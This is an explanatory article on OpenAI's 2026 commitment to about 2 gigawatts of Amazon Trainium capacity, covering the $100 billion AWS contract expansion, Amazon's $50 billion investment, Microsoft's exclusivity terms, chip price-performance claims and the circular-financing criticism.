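# OpenAI's commitment to 2 gigawatts of Amazon Trainium capacity

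## What OpenAI and Amazon agreed

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Trainium, a chip that Amazon designs for artificial intelligence. The commitment is part of a $100 billion, eight-year expansion of OpenAI's contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon business that rents out computing capacity. Amazon agreed the same day to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and had paid all of it by the end of July. The Trainium capacity starts coming into service in 2027.

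OpenAI and Amazon describe the deal as a way to get AI computing at lower cost, while critics describe it as Amazon giving OpenAI money to buy Amazon's products. Much of the disagreement depends on the deal's terms, and the companies have published only some of them.

### Chips, clouds and gigawatts

Trainium is a family of AI accelerators developed by Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs. Running an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time, and an AI accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, describes Trainium as a lower-cost alternative to them. The current generation is Trainium3.

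AI companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training builds a model from data, and for a leading model it occupies many thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, so demand for it grows with the number of users and how much they ask. What OpenAI intends to run on Trainium matters because a chip can be good at inference but less suited to training.

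OpenAI is renting Trainium chips from Amazon through a cloud contract. Amazon makes, installs and owns the chips, builds the data centers, arranges the electricity and keeps the machines running, and OpenAI pays AWS for access. Small cloud customers can rent by the hour and stop at any time, but a customer of OpenAI's size commits to a total amount over several years, because the provider has to spend billions of dollars before the first machine is switched on.

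The companies measure the commitment by the electrical power, in gigawatts, that the computing capacity can draw. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. GeekWire describes the unit as a proxy for the scale of computing involved. The industry has started measuring capacity this way partly because electricity and grid connections have become hard to get, and partly because the number of chips is a poor measure when one chip can do several times as much computing as another.

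Power is a poor guide to the amount of computing. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that Matt Garman, the AWS chief executive, said Trainium4, the next generation, will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. If that holds, a gigawatt of Trainium4 will do about twice the work of a gigawatt of Trainium3, so the amount of computing in 2 gigawatts could vary widely with the mix of chips. OpenAI and Amazon also did not specify in February whether the figure covers only the computers or also the cooling and other equipment around them.

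### From $38 billion to $138 billion

OpenAI's first large contract with AWS was for Nvidia GPUs, not Trainium. On 3 November 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement for hundreds of thousands of GB200 and GB300 GPUs, with the option of adding tens of millions of ordinary processors (CPUs) for AI agents. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, calling on other software as they go. OpenAI expected to have all the contracted capacity in place before the end of 2026 and could expand in 2027 and beyond. It planned to use the machines for ChatGPT's inference and for training new models.

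AWS vice-president Dave Brown said that OpenAI would have dedicated infrastructure and was already using part of it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Taps AWS in $38 Billion Cloud Partnership Deal*. The first phase used existing AWS data centers. The article also reported that the contract covered only Nvidia chips for the time being but might later extend to other processors.

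Less than four months later, on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an expansion of the $38 billion contract "by $100 billion over 8 years". The expansion includes a commitment by OpenAI to consume approximately 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon published the same terms in the same words. The two contracts total $138 billion.

The $100 billion is the value of the whole expansion, of which the Trainium commitment is one part. The rest could be for more Nvidia GPUs, CPUs, storage or networking. Neither company has published a breakdown or a separate price for Trainium, so dividing $100 billion by 2 gigawatts gives only an upper limit on what OpenAI has committed to pay per gigawatt of Trainium capacity.

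OpenAI is to pay AWS the $100 billion for services over eight years. That commitment is also separate from the $50 billion Amazon paid OpenAI for shares, although the two appeared in one announcement.

Neither company gave a start date for the Trainium capacity in February. On 29 April, Amazon (2026) listed the OpenAI commitment among the highlights of its first-quarter results and stated that it "begins ramping in 2027". Ramping means bringing capacity into service in stages, so the first part should arrive in 2027. Amazon did not say when the full 2 gigawatts would be running. The 2027 start follows the earlier contract, under which OpenAI's Nvidia capacity at AWS was due to be complete by the end of 2026.

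The commitment covers Trainium3 and Trainium4. In February OpenAI expected Trainium4 deliveries to begin in 2027, and in December Garman said at AWS's annual conference that Trainium4 servers should start to reach production in the second half of 2027. On that schedule, any capacity AWS switches on for OpenAI in the first half of 2027 will have to be Trainium3.

### What OpenAI plans to run on Trainium

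OpenAI named two products in February that the capacity would support, and left room for others under the heading of "other advanced workloads".

One of the two is the Stateful Runtime Environment, which OpenAI and AWS are building together. "Stateful" means that it saves information between requests, whereas most programs that use an AI model start from nothing each time. An agent running in it can remember earlier work, stay connected to the tools and data it needs, and keep its permissions, which matters for jobs that take hours or days. AWS sells the environment, now called Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, through Amazon Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several companies.

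The other product is Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build, deploy and manage teams of AI agents. AWS became its exclusive third-party cloud distributor, so a company buying Frontier from a cloud provider rather than directly from OpenAI would go to Amazon.

Both products serve customers, and OpenAI described the Trainium commitment under a heading about "growing Amazon customer demand", which sounds like inference. OpenAI had explicitly mentioned training when it announced the Nvidia contract in November, but did not do so for Trainium. Amazon's April wording goes beyond the two named products, saying that OpenAI will use the capacity to "power its frontier models and advanced workloads". In the next item on the same list, Amazon wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and a much longer-standing user of Trainium, would use its own capacity to "train and power" its models. The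 contrast may be an accident of drafting. "Advanced workloads" could include training, and nothing in the published terms forbids it. But neither company has publicly committed OpenAI to training a model on Trainium, and the 2 gigawatt commitment is not evidence that OpenAI will.

In the February agreement, OpenAI also committed to developing customized models for Amazon's own developers to use, alongside Amazon's in-house Nova models, in products for Amazon's customers. This part of the agreement had no stated connection to Trainium.

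### Microsoft's part

For most of OpenAI's history as a large company, its agreements with Microsoft would have restricted it from making this deal. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and held a stake of roughly 27 percent after a restructuring in October 2025. It was OpenAI's only cloud provider for about two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks $38B AI infrastructure deal with AWS* (2025), and then held a right of first refusal, which let it take OpenAI's business for new computing capacity before any other provider could.

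Separate restrictions governed where OpenAI could rent computers and where customers could buy access to its models. The two restrictions ended at different times.

The restriction on renting ended first. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement in which it gave up the right of first refusal and OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI announced its $38 billion contract with AWS six days later.

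The October agreement kept the restriction on selling. OpenAI could develop products jointly with other companies, but any APIs developed this way had to run exclusively on Azure. Non-API products could run on any cloud. An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software send requests to another, and it is how most businesses build OpenAI's models into their own products.

This explains much of how the February deal was structured. On the day OpenAI and Amazon announced it, Microsoft (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, the ordinary kind in which a program sends a prompt, gets a response and the connection ends. Any stateless requests arising from Amazon's collaboration with OpenAI would also run on Azure. Amazon therefore could not simply put OpenAI's latest models on Bedrock and charge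 for each request, as it did with other developers' models, but it could sell a stateful environment for agents.

Microsoft and OpenAI insisted that nothing in their October terms had changed. The October announcement, however, referred to API products in general and did not use the word "stateless". The published texts do not show whether the full contract already distinguished stateless APIs from others or the two companies later agreed on a narrower reading.

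OpenAI and Amazon said that the Trainium capacity would support demand for Frontier, but Microsoft and OpenAI said the same day that Frontier would continue to run on Azure. GeekWire took this to mean that Amazon would distribute Frontier while it stayed on Microsoft's servers. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a different account, in which customers who buy Frontier through Amazon get it through Bedrock and customers who buy from OpenAI get it through Azure. The second account fits the Trainium commitment better, because Frontier would be unlikely to create demand for chips in Amazon's data centers if it ran entirely in Microsoft's.

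The question lost most of its importance two months later, on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again and published the terms. Both companies stated that OpenAI "can now serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they require. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, now up to a total cap, while Microsoft will stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. According to the February statement, OpenAI's payments include a share of revenue from its partnerships with other cloud providers, so Microsoft has some financial interest in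 what OpenAI sells through Amazon.

Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft for business customers, saw the amendment as formal approval of what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with both AWS and Google's cloud. That is fair about renting computers, but it understates the change for sales, because the February statement had kept stateless access to OpenAI's models only on Azure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) emphasized that Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models.

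On 28 April, a day after OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was restructured, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, its coding agent Codex, and Bedrock Managed Agents were coming to Bedrock in limited preview, a trial stage open to selected customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* considered Managed Agents the centerpiece and identified it as the stateful runtime environment announced in February. AWS customers had been able to use OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, since 2025. April was the first time they could get OpenAI's best models through Amazon.

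### The partnership at re:Invent in December 2026

The business on Bedrock then grew quickly. Amazon (2026) logged the rollout of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Codex in June, the general release of the three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, two cybersecurity models for eligible customers in August, and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September. Amazon charged the same prices as OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 models, and customers could count this spending toward their existing AWS commitments.

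At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Garman on stage at re:Invent, the AWS conference in Las Vegas. Altman said that OpenAI had expected a lot of demand through Bedrock and had still underestimated it (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security*). Customers running OpenAI models on Bedrock included JPMorgan Chase, Amgen and Autodesk. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) wrote that in less than six months its models had grown faster on Bedrock than those of any other provider. OpenAI gave no revenue or usage figures, and growth rates tend to be high when a provider starts from zero, so it is hard to estimate from this claim how many gigawatts OpenAI needs.

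Most of the news at the conference was about cybersecurity. OpenAI brought its GPT-6 Cyber model to Bedrock and promised a stronger version, GPT-6.2 Cyber, soon. It also offered customers in essential services up to $25 million in AWS credits, at $50,000 each. The companies launched a joint program of engineers to help customers deploy the models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had made it easier for companies to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organizations, through AWS's online marketplace.

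Managed Agents had moved from a limited preview to a public one. In February OpenAI had expected to launch the environment within a few months, and it did. But nine months after the announcement, the first product OpenAI had named as a reason for the Trainium commitment was still not in general release.

None of this activity shows how much progress has been made on the Trainium capacity. OpenAI's growth on Bedrock in 2026 came before the commitment starts to ramp up in 2027, and Amazon's log of the launches does not name the accelerators that run OpenAI's models. Mzekandaba's account of Altman's appearance with Garman covers security, customer demand and Altman's expectations for 2027, but gives no update on the 2 gigawatts. The closest thing to an update was Garman's estimate of when Trainium4 would arrive, which applied to AWS customers in general.

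### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI and Amazon signed a cloud services agreement and a Joint Collaboration Agreement on 27 February, but neither is public. GeekWire found that Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator mention them but don't include their text. The filings do include a heavily redacted copy of the agreement for Amazon's investment.

Amazon and OpenAI have not said which data centers will hold the capacity, or whether AWS will build new ones for it. They have published no delivery schedule beyond the starting year. OpenAI would have most of the 2 gigawatts for several years of the eight-year term if it arrives in 2027 and 2028, but would have the full amount for only a short part of the term if the build-up takes until the early 2030s. The split between Trainium3 and Trainium4 is also unknown. It affects how much computing OpenAI gets, because Trainium4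 should do about twice the work for the same power.

The public terms also leave OpenAI's financial commitment unclear. "Committing to consume" could mean that OpenAI must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, which is common in large supply contracts. It could also mean that OpenAI has yearly minimums well below the full amount, or that it can move spending from Trainium to Nvidia chips. The public terms don't cover what happens if Trainium4 is late or slower than promised, or whether OpenAI may leave early and at what cost. GeekWire established that Amazon's obligation to invest its remaining $35 billion would end if the Joint Collaboration Agreement ended. That gave OpenAI a reason to keep the collaboration going until Amazon paid the money, which it has since done.

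OpenAI's planned public offering may eventually fill some of these gaps, because a company going public in the United States has to describe its major obligations to investors. OpenAI filed the first paperwork confidentially in June 2026, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026), so only the regulator received it. Amazon attached a legal caution to the February announcement, warning that the capacity, performance and delivery timing of Trainium chips, which cover most of what OpenAI is paying for, might differ from its expectations. Such cautions are routine in corporate announcements.

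## Why OpenAI and Amazon say the commitment pays

OpenAI wants more computing capacity than it can get, and Amazon says its Trainium chip does more work per dollar than Nvidia's chips. Altman and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made that case together on the day of the deal. In CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had looked at the growth ahead and realized it did not have enough computing capacity to support it. Jassy said OpenAI wouldn't use Trainium if the chip weren't compelling.

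The two companies have since added that the contract reserves capacity during a shortage, that AWS pays to build that capacity, and that the contract puts OpenAI's models close to the data of AWS's business customers. Jassy has also argued, in general terms, that having a choice of chips lowers prices.

### More work per dollar

OpenAI sells the output of its models, so the cost of running them limits what it can charge and how much it can sell. In April 2026 Altman told Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, that OpenAI was something like an "intelligence factory". He said it wanted to produce as much as possible at the lowest price, and that customers didn't care whether the models ran on GPUs or Trainium chips. He also thought demand would be essentially unlimited at a low enough price. If so, a cheaper chip would increase OpenAI's sales as well as its margin.

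Amazon can undercut Nvidia because it designs the chip itself. A cloud company that buys GPUs pays Nvidia's profit margin and then adds its own. ABI Research, a technology research firm, says AWS, Google and Microsoft are all investing in their own chips because these cost less than GPUs. Amazon doesn't intend to pass on the whole saving. In a shareholder letter published in April, Jassy said he expected Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending at scale. He also expected it to add several percentage points to Amazon's operating margin, compared with using other companies' chips for inference.

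Amazon expresses the customer's share of the gain as price-performance, the computing work a dollar buys. Jassy wrote in the letter that Trainium2, the previous generation, had about 30 percent better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 was 30 to 40 percent better than Trainium2. At a 30 percent gain, the same work costs 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77 percent of the original price. Together, the two claims imply that a dollar buys 1.69 (1.3 × 1.3) to 1.82 (1.3 × 1.4) times as much work on Trainium3 as on the GPUs Trainium2 was compared with.

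| Comparison | Work per dollar | Price of the same work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainium2 with "comparable GPUs" | 1.30 times | 77% |
| Trainium3 with Trainium2 | 1.30 to 1.40 times | 71% to 77% |
| Trainium3 with the GPUs in the first row | 1.69 to 1.82 times | 55% to 59% |

The very large apparent discount in the last row is relative to old GPUs. Fortune (2025) quoted Jassy in July 2025, while Amazon was still working on Trainium3, claiming a 30 to 40 percent advantage over the GPUs then on the market. The "comparable GPUs" are therefore probably ones that customers could rent by mid-2025, but OpenAI's capacity doesn't start arriving until 2027.

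Jassy used the same range when the deal was announced, and Amazon quoted him as saying that Trainium "gives them 30 to 40% better price performance". He didn't specify the Trainium generation or the GPU he was comparing it with. He may have been repeating the Trainium2 figure, although OpenAI's commitment is for Trainium3 and Trainium4. If he meant Trainium3 against newer GPUs, then the work GPUs do per dollar would have risen by 21 to 40 percent since the earlier comparison.

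Altman then restated the figure as "30 to 40% less expensive", which is a bigger claim. Price-performance that is 30 to 40 percent better makes the same work 23 to 29 percent cheaper. Trainium's price-performance would have to be 43 to 67 percent better to make the work 30 to 40 percent cheaper.

Nvidia's chips have improved again since then. On 1 December, Garman announced that AWS was now renting out servers with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, Haranas reported. Garman said they had two and a half times the inference performance of the earlier GB300 servers. The gain per dollar depends on the rent. If the rent were twice as high, a dollar would buy 25 percent more inference. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) reported in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Trainium3 beat the GB300 on performance per dollar in an independent test, but by 2027 the GB300 will no longer be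 Trainium's main competitor. Amazon's answer is Trainium4. Garman said its performance was exceeding Amazon's projections, but he was describing the hardware, not the rent.

OpenAI's own saving depends on the unpublished price in its contract, and could be larger or smaller than any of these percentages.

### Capacity during a shortage

Altman told Stratechery that far more customers asked for extra capacity at any price than argued about the price. If that is right, OpenAI loses more by running out of computing than by paying somewhat too much for it. Trainium then only has to bring in enough revenue to cover its rent, and this argument could hold even if Amazon's price-performance figures were wrong.

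There is plenty of evidence of a shortage, most of it from Amazon. Early in February Amazon reported that customers had taken all of its Trainium2 capacity, about 1.4 million chips, and that it expected commitments for nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by the middle of 2026. In the April letter Jassy described Trainium3 as "nearly fully-subscribed" and wrote that customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, about 18 months before it would be broadly available. In July he told investors that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). By late October AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or more than 6,000 a day (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), and Jassy said that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as AWS installed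 it.

Reserving capacity is valuable because lead times are long. Jassy told CNBC that AWS spends money on infrastructure 18 to 24 months before it comes into use, so a company that wants a lot of computing capacity in 2028 has to commit in 2026. By July, five months after OpenAI signed, customers had reserved most of AWS's 2027 capacity, according to a summary that VectorShift published with a transcript of Amazon's results call.

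However, OpenAI's own expected orders may have helped make Trainium3 look scarce. A few weeks before announcing the deal, Amazon forecast that the chip would sell out. But Jassy told CNBC that the two companies had been talking for a while and that the deal was "very much in our projections" when Amazon set out its spending plans that month. Selling out during a general shortage is also weak evidence that customers prefer the chip.

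The shortage may not last all eight years of the commitment. If supply catches up with demand around 2030, OpenAI could be paying 2026 prices for chips that are several generations old, depending on the contract's undisclosed terms for prices and upgrades.

### Bargaining with Nvidia

Altman and Jassy avoided presenting the deal as a move against Nvidia. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in the same funding round as Amazon, and AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Jassy came closest on the July call, when he said that choice was good for customers, competition and "driving the cost of inference down".

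A buyer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips has to accept Nvidia's price or go without. Once OpenAI's models run well on Trainium, it can credibly threaten to place its next order elsewhere, which can lower the price of the GPUs it continues to buy. OpenAI can bargain this way even if the commitment doesn't displace Nvidia. ABI Research didn't expect it to, because the Trainium capacity comes on top of OpenAI's earlier Nvidia contract with AWS.

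The bargaining and scarcity benefits are unlikely to be largest at the same time. While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other customers, losing an order from OpenAI costs it little. If supply caught up with demand, OpenAI would have more leverage, but its reserved capacity would be worth less. The commitment therefore gives OpenAI some protection whether chips are scarce or plentiful.

### Amazon spends first

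Jassy wrote in the April letter that AWS pays for land, power, buildings, chips and networking equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill a customer for them. The buildings last 30 years or more and the chips five or six. Renting spares OpenAI from raising the construction money and from owning data centers it may not want in the 2040s.

Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier. Amazon attributed most of the change to purchases of property and equipment, mainly for AI, though only part of that spending can be for OpenAI.

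Amazon expects to recover what it spends on the equipment and make a profit. Jassy said in July that servers and networking equipment take a little less than three years to break even on average, while AWS is now selling most of its AI capacity on contracts of at least five years. After breaking even, the equipment produces cash for another two or three years. Customers as a group therefore pay more than the servers cost, and OpenAI mostly gains time to pay. That can be a good bargain for a company whose revenue is growing quickly. Altman made roughly this point to CNBC, saying that the investment has to come early and the revenue follows.

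Amazon and OpenAI share the risk of weak demand. In the letter, Jassy cited OpenAI's commitment as an example of the customer agreements that make AWS's capital spending predictable. Amazon pays for construction because OpenAI has promised to use the capacity.

### Next to the customers' data

Jassy argues that companies want to run AI close to their other applications and data, and that more of that data is in AWS than anywhere else. Distance adds a delay that a person waiting for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice, but the delays add up for an agent, which may query a company's databases hundreds of times during one job.

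Security probably matters more. Garman told Stratechery that Bedrock Managed Agents keeps customers' data inside their own private sections of AWS, where they have already set access rules. Stratechery argued that many businesses cared first about getting AI models on the cloud they already used, and that this had helped Anthropic while OpenAI's models were tied to Microsoft. Altman said OpenAI was "clearly thrilled to get access to AWS customers".

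Amazon reported in October that Fortune 500 companies had spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, although that figure includes spending on every developer's models, not just OpenAI's.

This is a much stronger reason for OpenAI to be in AWS's data centers than to use Trainium there, because an Nvidia GPU in the same building is just as close to the customer's data. Garman said in April that Managed Agents would run on both Nvidia GPUs and Trainium, with more of the work moving to Trainium over time.

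### The Graviton precedent

Jassy cites customers' move to Graviton, a CPU for ordinary server work that Amazon introduced in 2018, as evidence that they will move to Trainium. Before Graviton, he wrote in the letter, virtually all such work ran on Intel's chips. He wrote that Graviton offers up to 40 percent better price-performance than other server processors, and that 98 percent of the 1,000 largest customers of EC2, AWS's server rental service, now use it extensively. He wrote that the same shift is now under way in AI.

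Graviton shows that Amazon can design a competitive chip and persuade cautious companies to adopt it. But the 98 percent figure counts customers, not the share of their computing that runs on the chip, so it doesn't show how much of Intel's business within AWS has moved to Graviton.

The move to Graviton was also fairly easy. Much server software is in languages such as Java and Python, which run on many kinds of processor, and programmers can often adapt the rest by recompiling it (translating the code again for the new chip). AI software is harder to move. Its speed depends on kernels, small routines that engineers tune to a particular accelerator's memory and arithmetic units. They have done most of that tuning for Nvidia's GPUs. A model may run on a new chip but waste much of its computing power until engineers rewrite the kernels.

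AWS CEO Matt Garman told Stratechery that the number of teams programming accelerators directly might be 5 or 20 or 100, but not millions, because most of the world's inference uses a handful of models. Thousands of companies had to move their own software to Graviton, Amazon's CPU, whereas OpenAI's engineers can do the work on Trainium for all of OpenAI's customers, who don't need to know which chip they are using. I expect this to matter more than how hard it is to move any single model.

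OpenAI will have to do more tuning for new models and new generations of Trainium. The work was also at an early stage in April, when Altman said that OpenAI was "quite excited to get these models running on Trainium". And Amazon faces a stronger competitor in Nvidia than it did in Intel when Graviton appeared. Intel was then years late with a new manufacturing process, whereas Nvidia has just more than doubled the inference performance of its servers.

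### What would have to be true

The commitment will save OpenAI money if Trainium3 and Trainium4 remain cheaper per unit of work than the Nvidia chips on sale from 2027 onward. They have to be cheaper for OpenAI's own models at the price in its contract, and the savings have to exceed the cost of adapting those models.

If Trainium only matches Nvidia on cost, OpenAI can still benefit from the commitment, provided Amazon delivers on time and computing stays scarce for most of the contract. If Trainium costs more and the shortage ends, the remaining arguments are that OpenAI would be close to AWS's customers and could leave the construction to Amazon. Those are too weak to justify the commitment, because OpenAI can get both benefits by renting Nvidia GPUs from AWS, as it already does.

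In every case, OpenAI needs enough paying customers to keep 2 gigawatts of chips in use. Altman acknowledged this when CNBC asked about Amazon investing in a company that would then buy its services. "This only makes sense if new revenue flows into the whole AI ecosystem," he said.

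## Why critics say Amazon financed its own customer

Altman was answering a criticism that many AI deals now attract. Critics call a deal circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The supplier's sales rise and the customer seems to have chosen the product on merit, but part of the money came from the supplier. In the late 1990s, the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent phone companies money to buy their equipment. When many of those companies failed, Lucent and Nortel lost both the loans and the customers.

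Jim Chanos, an investor best known for betting against Enron before it collapsed, asked in October 2025 why sellers kept subsidizing buyers if demand for computing was really infinite. The chipmaker AMD had by then offered its own shares to OpenAI as part of a chip sale. His question applies at least as strongly to Amazon, which can already rent out AI capacity almost as fast as it installs it and so shouldn't need to invest $50 billion in a customer.

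The investment also makes the deal weaker evidence for Trainium. OpenAI preferred Trainium with a $50 billion investment to its other options, but it might have turned down Trainium without the money.

OpenAI gave Amazon shares in return for the $50 billion, so any subsidy is the amount by which Amazon overpaid for them. If an investor with nothing to sell to OpenAI would have valued the same shares at $40 billion, then OpenAI in effect received a discount of $10 billion, or 10 percent, on a $100 billion contract.

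Nobody outside the companies can work out the real figure. The Japanese investment group SoftBank put $30 billion into the same round at the same valuation, $730 billion before the new money, which suggests that Amazon didn't pay an unusual price. But Nvidia put in another $30 billion, so two of OpenAI's chip suppliers provided $80 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced that day. Without them, OpenAI might have raised less, or at a lower valuation.

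Accounting rules make such deals look good for the supplier. AWS books OpenAI's payments as revenue, while Amazon records its $50 billion investment in OpenAI as an asset, not as a cost of winning the business. If the shares rise, Amazon can also book the gain as profit. This has already happened with Anthropic, another Trainium customer that Amazon has invested in. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, shows about $16.8 billion of gains in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from its Anthropic holdings. Amazon's total pre-tax profit that quarter was $39.8 billion.

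### The terms of the $50 billion

Amazon split the investment into two parts. It agreed to buy $15 billion of preferred shares on 31 March 2026, subject to some closing conditions, and set out the terms for the rest in a separate letter. In Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), an Amazon subsidiary agreed to buy another 50,895,254 shares for about $35 billion, and Amazon guaranteed the payment. That is about $687.69 a share, the same price as in the first part. Apart from technical adjustments, the price was fixed, so it would not change if OpenAI's value rose or fell before the purchase.

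Amazon could end up buying the remaining shares in three ways:

| What happens | When Amazon pays | How much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon chooses to buy | Six business days after it notifies OpenAI | All or any part |
| A "Mandatory Funding Event" | Five business days after OpenAI notifies Amazon | Everything left |
| OpenAI prepares to list its shares | Four weeks after OpenAI's notice, or five business days after its public filing, whichever is later | Everything left |

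Amazon redacted the definition of "Mandatory Funding Event". Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice that accompanied the letter, referred only to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones". According to *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), an article from the financial data firm Calcbench, the Financial Times reported that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

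Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the letter had no AGI milestone, but the remark doesn't rule one out, because such a milestone would trigger a payment rather than end a deal.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June, but that alone did not oblige Amazon to pay anything, because Amazon's deadline depended on a public filing.

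Even after a trigger, Amazon could refuse to pay if OpenAI had failed to meet certain conditions. For example, OpenAI could not be in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, or have signed an agreement to sell itself. The companies also needed regulatory approval for the purchase. Amazon could waive conditions that protected it.

Two of the conditions are completely redacted. One concerns "Specified Event(s)", a term whose definition is also missing. The other is headed "Commercial Agreements" and has two parts, both blacked out. The definitions include "Material Breach", a term that appears nowhere else in the published text, so it must appear in a redacted passage, most likely under "Commercial Agreements". Amazon may have kept the right to withhold the money if OpenAI seriously broke its cloud contract or another commercial agreement, although that is an inference from one defined term.

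Amazon explained the redactions in standard language, saying the missing information "is not material" and is of a kind it treats as confidential. Critics of the deal would consider the "Commercial Agreements" condition very material, because it may make Amazon's investment depend on OpenAI's purchases.

Amazon's commitment to invest was due to expire on 31 December 2028 if Amazon hadn't paid by then, or earlier if the Joint Collaboration Agreement ended. It would also end 12 months after a listing if a Specified Event had occurred before the listing and was still unresolved. After Amazon's first-quarter report, Calcbench pointed out that Amazon was certain to invest only $15 billion of the much larger headline figure.

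### How the letter connects to Trainium

GeekWire described the investment and the cloud partnership as contractually linked. The companies signed two commercial agreements on 27 February, and the investment is contractually linked to one of them, the Joint Collaboration Agreement. In its notice, Amazon described that agreement as covering services that use OpenAI's models, which would become available to Amazon and on AWS. The $100 billion of cloud services, including the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, is in the other agreement, which may or may not be linked to the investment.

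The published clause on early expiry mentions only the Joint Collaboration Agreement and doesn't cover OpenAI abandoning the cloud contract. Amazon could have addressed that in the redacted conditions or the collaboration agreement, but nothing published confirms this.

No published term requires OpenAI to spend Amazon's money on Trainium. The letter contains neither the word "Trainium" nor any rule on how OpenAI should use the proceeds. Two related documents, the share purchase agreement and an "Investment Letter", could contain such a rule, but Amazon did not attach either to its notice.

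An explicit rule requiring OpenAI to spend Amazon's $50 billion on AWS would make little difference to the critics' argument. If OpenAI spends that money on salaries and Nvidia chips instead, it can put that much more of its other cash toward AWS. A rule would matter more for judging what the two companies intended.

Amazon stated in its quarterly report that the $100 billion expansion includes "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", which counts slightly in Trainium's favor. If OpenAI had accepted the chips only to get the investment, it would have had less reason to negotiate over how well they work. The clause could equally mean that OpenAI had doubts about the chips, and Amazon hasn't published the standards they must meet.

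### Amazon paid before it had to

Amazon invested $15.0 billion in OpenAI between January and March 2026, according to its first-quarter report. Its next quarterly filing, on 31 July, covered the other $35 billion. Amazon paid $13.7 billion of this in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, as PYMNTS reported in *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 took the same figures from the filing in *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

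OpenAI had not gone public by then. In *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, 张 cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had not reached the technical milestone either. PYMNTS noted that Amazon gave no reason for paying.

The size of the payments also suggests that Amazon made them voluntarily. Either trigger would normally have forced it to buy all the remaining shares at once, but it bought about two fifths of them in the second quarter. The amounts alone don't prove this, because the letter allowed a partial purchase if the law permitted only some of the shares to change hands.

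Paying early on these terms is a little strange for an investor. Amazon had a fixed price and could have kept its cash until the end of 2028 while it watched how OpenAI did. If OpenAI had neither listed nor reached the milestone by then, Amazon could have declined to pay. Waiting became less valuable once OpenAI had started preparing for a public offering, because Amazon could expect to have to pay soon anyway. Amazon may also have had commercial reasons to pay, as critics would suspect.

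People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon deal. Amazon needed the April changes to sell OpenAI's full range of models on Bedrock, but not to gain a Trainium customer, because OpenAI had been free to rent computers from AWS since October 2025. This suggests that selling those models was one of Amazon's reasons for investing.

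This partly answers Chanos's question. Amazon may have invested mainly to get OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, with the Trainium commitment as a second benefit. The early-expiry clause fits that explanation, since it protected the collaboration on products. The deal would still be circular, because Amazon would be funding a company that pays it for computing. But Amazon would have had a reason to invest even if it could have rented every Trainium chip to someone else.

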